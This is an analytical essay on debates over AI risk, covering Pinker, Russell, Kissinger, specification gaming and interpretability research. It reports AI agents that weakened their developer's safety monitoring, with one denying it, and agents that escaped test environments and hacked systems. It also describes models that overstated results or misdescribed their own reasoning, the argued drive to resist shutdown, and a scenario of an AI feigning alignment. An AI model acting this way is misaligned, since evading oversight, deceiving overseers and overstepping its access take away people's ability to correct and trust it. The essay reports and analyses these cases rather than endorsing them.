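Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Pinker calls the sudden version "foom" and answers it with a passage from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. If a superintelligent program thought of a better microprocessor to run on, somebody would still have to manufacture it, in a plant that needs enormous amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, airlocks and filters. So each round of improvement would have to wait for construction. Pinker adds that without human cooperation, an AGI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

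Aaronson replied by imagining a mammoth assessing the first humans. The mammoth reasons that humans are clever, but that cleverness is only one factor and mammoths are much bigger and stronger. It would be right in the short term, since intelligence does not automatically produce spears, but even the most paranoid mammoth could not have imagined half of what happened in the long term.

The mammoth example is a good answer to the brain-in-a-vat argument, but it doesn't support foom. Aaronson himself says the human takeover took between ten thousand and a million years. The example shows that physical limits delay a more intelligent species, and people, unlike mammoths, might use the delay to respond.

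Pinker gave a better version of his argument in 2022. Science depends on particle accelerators and clinical trials as well as on thinking, he wrote, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. A simple formula makes this exact. Let *w* be the share of research time that goes on waiting for the world, and let AI do the rest *s* times faster. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

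1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

If *w* is 20% and *s* is 1,000, the gain is just under fivefold. Pinker is right that this is far less than a thousandfold. But it would still compress ten years of progress into about two, which is alarming if the safety work needs the full ten.

There is now some evidence about real AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, used internal data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

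A test by the research group Epoch AI is evidence for the opposite view. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

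The two findings can both be true. AI may be very good at the parts of research that somebody can specify, such as writing and running code, and still be poor at coming up with new ideas. A doubling is also about what the formula would give if AI did half the work instantly and did not speed up the other half. So Pinker was right that real-world constraints slow progress, and nothing like foom has happened. Newport's dismissal of recursive self-improvement as a 1960s trope is harder to accept, because a slow version of it seems to have begun. It did not require AI to design a chip factory, since better software runs on existing chips.

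### Being smart is not wanting power

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competition that rewarded dominating rivals and hoarding resources. Engineers design AI, so it need not have such goals. It could think like the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He concludes that people who fear a power-hungry machine are confusing intelligence with the motives that humans evolved.

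This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses as a premise for the opposite conclusion. Pinker acknowledged the resemblance in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), where he called the term a "fancy-schmancy" name for David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

Russell's disagreement therefore rests on instrumental convergence. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that a capable machine will aim to survive and acquire resources whether or not engineers build in those desires, for the reasons Omohundro gave. On the podcast he said he knew of no serious thinker in the field who worried about a will to dominate.

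Pinker doesn't mention this argument in the 2018 passage, although it was in Bostrom's book. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had developed much of the case for danger, complained about the omission in a comment under Aaronson's review and called Pinker's reasoning on AI "horrifically bad".

By 2020 Pinker had answered with two examples. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because natural selection has shaped it to protect the colony rather than itself. Neither example weakens the argument much. An iPhone doesn't plan, so it has no use for intermediate aims. The bee does what Russell would predict, because it gives up its life exactly when that serves its goal. Bostrom's paper-clip machine would also let itself be scrapped if this led to more clips.

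Pinker's better argument was that customers would reject disobedient machines. Engineers could program a phone to whine and refuse orders when its battery ran low, he said, but "We wouldn't buy one." Companies do have a strong reason to sell obedient products. But the behaviour Russell fears would come from planning well towards a goal, which customers want, and it might appear only when a machine had the chance to act that way.

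### Misread orders and untested machines

Pinker's last argument targets the value alignment problem. He says the scenarios refute themselves because they depend on two absurd premises. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet so moronic that they gave it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet so imbecilic that it caused havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence, so he thinks a robot that responds to "kill the light" by shooting it belongs only in a television comedy.

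Aaronson thought this clashed with the rest of Pinker's case. If intelligence is a bundle of special-purpose tools that have no necessary connection with motives, then great intelligence could easily serve a goal that looks insane to people, as it often does in humans. Pinker can't consistently argue that an intelligent machine need not want conquest because goals are separate from intelligence, and also that it would be too intelligent to pursue paper clips.

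Pinker could answer that he meant only that a system that understands language will know what "make people happy" means, and so won't drug everyone by mistake. That is fair, but a system can understand a wish without having the goal of fulfilling it, just as a confidence trickster understands very well what the victim wants. Russell made the same point in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubted that a program could subvert society without understanding the trouble it caused. Russell wrote that the machine may well understand, but that the problems "are none of its concern".

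On the podcast Pinker objected that real engineers never give a machine just one goal. A car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, and an optimiser with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell called the number of goals a red herring because, however many a machine has, they add up to one ranking of possible futures. He argued that designers will always leave something out. For example, nobody lists the colour of the sky among human values, but people would be very upset if a machine changed it.

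He added that an optimiser will typically push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between *x*, which is on its list, and *y*, which is not. People's welfare is √*x* + √*y*, which is highest, at about 14.1, with 50 units of each. The machine maximises only √*x*, so it puts all 100 units into *x* and none into *y*, and welfare is only 10. Adding goals to the list helps only with the goals somebody thought of.

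A real case of this is usually called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described one in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by letting it try actions and reinforcing those that raised its score. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet its score was on average about 20% higher than that of human players.

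Pinker could fairly call the boat program stupid, since it had no concept of a race. But its designers were not stupid, and they still chose the wrong objective, though they caught the mistake in testing, as he would expect. Russell had a higher-stakes example in Facebook's use of clicks to decide what people saw. He raised it when Yann LeCun told him that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective. LeCun said the company had dropped that practice years ago and, when Russell asked why, replied that "it was the incorrect objective".

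Pinker and Russell also disagreed about how far testing can help. Pinker likes to quote Russell's own remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Russell replied that Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug. He said a superintelligence would be far harder to test, because testers would have to simulate all the ways it could use the world. He also argued that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, which Pinker was telling them not to bother doing. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", but he still thought the cancer and happiness scenarios were too far-fetched to help ordinary engineering.

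Pinker has turned out to be largely right about language. Current models work out what people mean from context very well, and none of the popular ones would respond to a request to turn off the light by shooting it. The worry that an AI would take instructions too literally, like a genie, seems to apply to an earlier kind of AI.

The misbehaviour that laboratories have disclosed is harder for Pinker to explain. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Fortune. ABC News then reported two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that can follow a complicated instruction can presumably understand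 that its owners want their monitoring left alone, so misunderstanding does not seem to fully explain the behaviour.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Pinker had pictured people testing the machine before plugging it in. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, though, and the companies found and published them. Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he did not think destruction by AI particularly plausible either, partly because he expected early warnings that would lead people to restrict further development. These incidents look like such warnings, but it is not yet clear whether restrictions will follow.

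### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September 2026, with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that such events reward put-downs and do little to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander agreed with him about debates but called his public writing on AI risk "dishonorable". By then Aaronson had also moved further from Pinker. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and was updating his views.

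Pinker's fullest recent statement is *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November 2026. It opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that 2027, which its authors considered the most likely year when they published, was only about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so it is too early to say that the prediction has failed.

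The AI in this scenario also differs from the paper-clip machine because it understands exactly what people want. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" before it turns on people. Pinker's argument about elementary blunders does not apply to it. To dismiss the scenario, he has to rely on his claims that engineers would not give an AI such aims, or that they would discover those aims in time.

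## Kissinger's essay: machines that decide without explaining

In 2018 Kissinger, like Pinker, treated AI turning on its creators as mainly a theme for science fiction. He worried more about what would happen to human reasoning if machines kept supplying good answers without giving reasons. The worry began at a conference about three years earlier, where he nearly skipped a session on AI but then heard a speaker describe a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Aware that he lacked technical competence, he organised informal discussions with technologists and scholars before writing the essay.

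In Kissinger's account, the printing press let the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, and the Age of Reason followed. He argues that the internet has since weakened the habit of reflection. Its users look things up without asking what they mean, social media distracts them from introspection, and politicians under pressure from many small groups have no time to think. In his view, AI goes further because it produces useful results that no human reasoning led to. He fears that if societies come to depend on such results, they may no longer be able to "interpret the world they inhabit in terms that are meaningful to them". He wonders whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

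Kissinger's historical argument is weak. Printers also sold manuals for hunting witches, and he offers no data showing that internet users reflect less than newspaper readers did. But his point about AI doesn't depend on that history, because someone could think that printing did as much harm as good and still worry about decisions that nobody can explain.

### Tay, Go and the driverless car

One of Kissinger's three concerns was that AI may produce unintended results. His example was the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and shut down 16 hours later. He thought Tay had failed to work out what its makers meant by "friendly" and "reasonable" language. He asked whether people could catch such failures early, or whether small deviations would build up into catastrophic ones.

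Tay is a weaker example than Kissinger supposed. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, though Tay produced others unprompted. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Tay did not misinterpret anything when it repeated a sentence on request, so those tweets mostly show that Microsoft failed to plan for hostile users.

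Kissinger also feared that AI would change human thought and values even when it did what people intended. He wrote that people had played Go partly to learn strategies that might help them elsewhere in life, whereas AI played only to win and changed the game by winning in a new way. He asked whether people could learn AlphaGo's unprecedented moves after seeing them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after AI overtook them, and they tried new moves more often. They evidently kept thinking about the game, though the study doesn't show whether they still value it for the same reasons.

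His remaining concern, and the most original, was that AI may reach the right answer but be unable to explain it. He imagined a driverless car forced to kill either a grandparent or a child. Asked to justify its choice, the car might truthfully reply "I don't know", because it followed mathematical principles, or "You would not understand". Better engineering might prevent another Tay, but this problem could grow as AI improves, because people have more reason to rely on a system that is usually right.

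### Does AI choose its own goals?

Kissinger wrote that ordinary automation deals with means, while AI deals with ends and "establishes its own objectives". This is false of AlphaGo, his main example, because DeepMind's engineers made winning its objective and the program could not choose another. Kissinger contradicted himself later in the essay, where he wrote that AI "knows only one purpose: to win".

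He also called AI "inherently unstable", arguing that AI systems constantly change as they take in new data. Tay did learn from its users, but AlphaZero's parameters stayed fixed after DeepMind finished training it. Most language models' parameters also stay fixed while people use them.

A weaker version of the claim, that a system can arrive at intermediate aims nobody gave it, is much easier to defend. AlphaGo could give up stones in one corner to gain territory elsewhere, although no programmer had told it when to do so. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about such aims, as are the cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring. People set the final objective but may not notice what a system does to reach it, which is a good reason to want explanations.

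### Three separate problems

The essay conflates a system that cannot explain itself, a result that nobody understands, and people who stop trying to understand, though each can happen without the others.

In March 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Scientific American's *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* points out that the car supplied data about its operations but could not explain why it hit her. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board were able to explain it in 2019. They found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

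People can rely on a result for a long time without understanding it and still try to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and researchers kept looking for the reason.

People can stop trying to work things out even when a machine explains its answers. A student can copy a correct, clearly explained answer without reading the explanation. Kissinger seems to have feared this most, since he warned that by "merely accepting the results" people could lose the capacity that is the essence of human cognition. Engineers can't fix this by building machines that give better explanations, because whether people keep trying depends on what schools, employers and professions reward.

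### What researchers and philosophers made of it

AI researchers wrote fairly little about the essay, and safety researchers wrote less. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, posted only a link to it with a one-sentence description.

*How does one determine that he's 5 years behind (and behind what)?*, a short online discussion among people interested in AI safety, is mostly about how well informed Kissinger was. One commenter thought he had made a serious effort to learn the field but had either missed the safety researchers or decided their work wasn't worth attention. The commenter took this as a sign that the researchers were failing to reach people with power. Another found Kissinger "remarkably clear" on several of the most important points and guessed that he had spoken to Russell, Bostrom or the physicist Max Tegmark. A third complained that he treated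 AlphaGo as evidence for a danger it does little to support.

The Scientific American article develops that last complaint, arguing that success at games with fixed rules does not necessarily carry over to insurance claims or supply chains, where regulations, markets and technologies keep changing. This was a good objection in 2018, but general-purpose models have since weakened it. The article also concedes Kissinger's best point, that it is very difficult to tell why an AI made a particular decision.

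Axios' *Will AI make us dumb?* (2018) collected reactions from half a dozen people in different fields. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, shared the worry that "human abilities may atrophy", but thought machines were more likely to advise people than to replace their judgement. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, called the AI of the day a tool, like a calculator. Stuart Shieber of Harvard said that people remain morally responsible and should not rely on such systems blindly. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to follow when a system is usually right and checking it takes longer than doing the work.

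The most thorough reply, *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* by the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019), denied that the Enlightenment was ending. Hui argued that it was a political movement as well as an intellectual one, and that European ships and weapons carried it around the world. In his view, modern technology embodies the Enlightenment's faith in universal reason, so the spread of AI continues it in another form. Hui suggested that Kissinger may have mistaken the West losing its lead for the end of the Enlightenment. He noted that Kissinger wrote his undergraduate thesis partly on Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of Western decline, and asked why an essay about philosophy should end by urging the United States to make AI a national priority.

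Hui wanted technology to develop in several directions, each rooted in a different culture's view of the world. He did not say what an AI built this way would do differently.

Hui and Kissinger mean different things by "Enlightenment". If it means the spread of rational technique, Hui is right that AI extends it. Kissinger meant individuals using their own reason instead of accepting authority, which more powerful technology could weaken even as the technology spreads. Hui's reply therefore leaves Kissinger's worry about machines that decide without explaining mostly unanswered.

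### The memo and the commission

Kissinger ended by suggesting "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers" to develop a national vision for AI. In the same month, May 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis sent President Trump a memo asking for a national AI strategy and a presidential commission. VentureBeat, citing a New York Times report, says Mattis quoted Kissinger's essay in the memo. The memo's phrase "transformation of the human condition" comes from the essay. MeriTalk dates the memo to shortly after 10 May, when the White House announced its own AI committee.

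That August, Trump signed a defence act that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018) describes. ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) shows that members of the House had introduced a bill for the commission on 20 March, about two months before Kissinger's essay appeared. A Senate version followed on 9 May, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). Mattis evidently found the essay useful for making his case, but nothing in this sequence shows that it influenced Trump or Congress.

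This was also not the commission Kissinger had wanted. EPIC's *Index of Exhibits*, a privacy group's collection of the commission's papers, lists the 15 members, including Eric Schmidt as chairman, the heads of Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Google's cloud AI business, and scientists and former officials. Their legal task was to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. They set up a project on ethics, but the commission still largely fit Kissinger's complaint that governments would rather study AI's uses for security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition.

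### Kissinger's later views

Schmidt also co-wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. The political scientist Joseph Nye, reviewing it for Project Syndicate, called it fascinating and highlighted its warning that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. The Nation's review, *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, was hostile. Its reviewer found the book a strange mixture of Schmidt's enthusiasm and Kissinger's gloom, and thought the authors had largely accepted AI promoters' claims as fact.

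After ChatGPT appeared, the three men restated the 2018 idea in a 2023 essay that Gizmodo quotes, writing that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". This wording is better than the original because it is more precise. It leaves room for the machine's answers to be true, and places the problem in the failure of the people who receive them to understand more.

Kissinger's other fears moved closer to Musk's. Shortly before his hundredth birthday, Fortune (2023) reported that he was urging governments to deal with AI's hazards, much as he had once worked against the spread of nuclear weapons. Later that month he said that a point was near at which "the machines can refuse to be shut off" (Fortune, 2023). The paper-clip machine behaves this way, and his 2018 essay had given such scenarios one sentence. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Graham Allison,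 a Harvard political scientist, called AI "in some ways even more terrifying" than nuclear weapons and asked whether it might help small groups make deadly viruses or undermine nuclear deterrence. They wanted the United States and China to work together on limits.

Kissinger died in November 2023. *Genesis*, which he wrote with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, came out a year later with the word "hope" in its subtitle. The Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) counts *Genesis* as his twenty-second and last book.

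### How much researchers can explain

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI system reaches its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of "features" that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced which features led to an answer, then altered some of them to check. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and the model answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

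The same researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one, which it had not used.

Kissinger had imagined a machine that would say it didn't know, or that people wouldn't understand. He did not consider a machine that gives a fluent but false account of itself, which is arguably worse because it discourages people from looking further. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

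Interpretability can catch some of these false accounts, but Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured just part of what the network was doing. The models in both studies are now old. Still, OpenAI could not fully explain why its agents had weakened its monitoring, so the problem Kissinger identified remains.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that were missing from human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, let them study AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new positions. All four improved. This is a tiny group of exceptional players, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what a machine has discovered if somebody extracts it.

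### A proof in 17 million lines

Mathematics is a hard case for Kissinger's argument, because a proof consists of reasons. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

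The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from steps it has already accepted. People then need to check that the theorem as coded is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an assumption, but they do not need to follow the argument. Lean's community certified the proof the next day.

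So the machine's output includes every reason for its correct answer, but there are far too many for anyone to read. At ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, a person would need almost ten years to get through them. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both by computer. At the same pace, the shorter one would take about 16 days. That makes serious study possible, but someone who read every step of either version might still not see why the theorem is true.

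Mathematicians had already begun to argue about this. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They thought AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Kissinger had said much the same about Go and chess: "the games are not only about winning; they are about thinking."

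The medallists' complaint is more about people and incentives than about opaque machines. Mathematicians could spend years turning the Riemann proof into something they can teach, as they have with other long proofs, and AI could help them. But they will do so only if universities and journals still reward the effort once the theorem is known to be true. Two weeks after the proof appeared, it is too early to tell whether they will.
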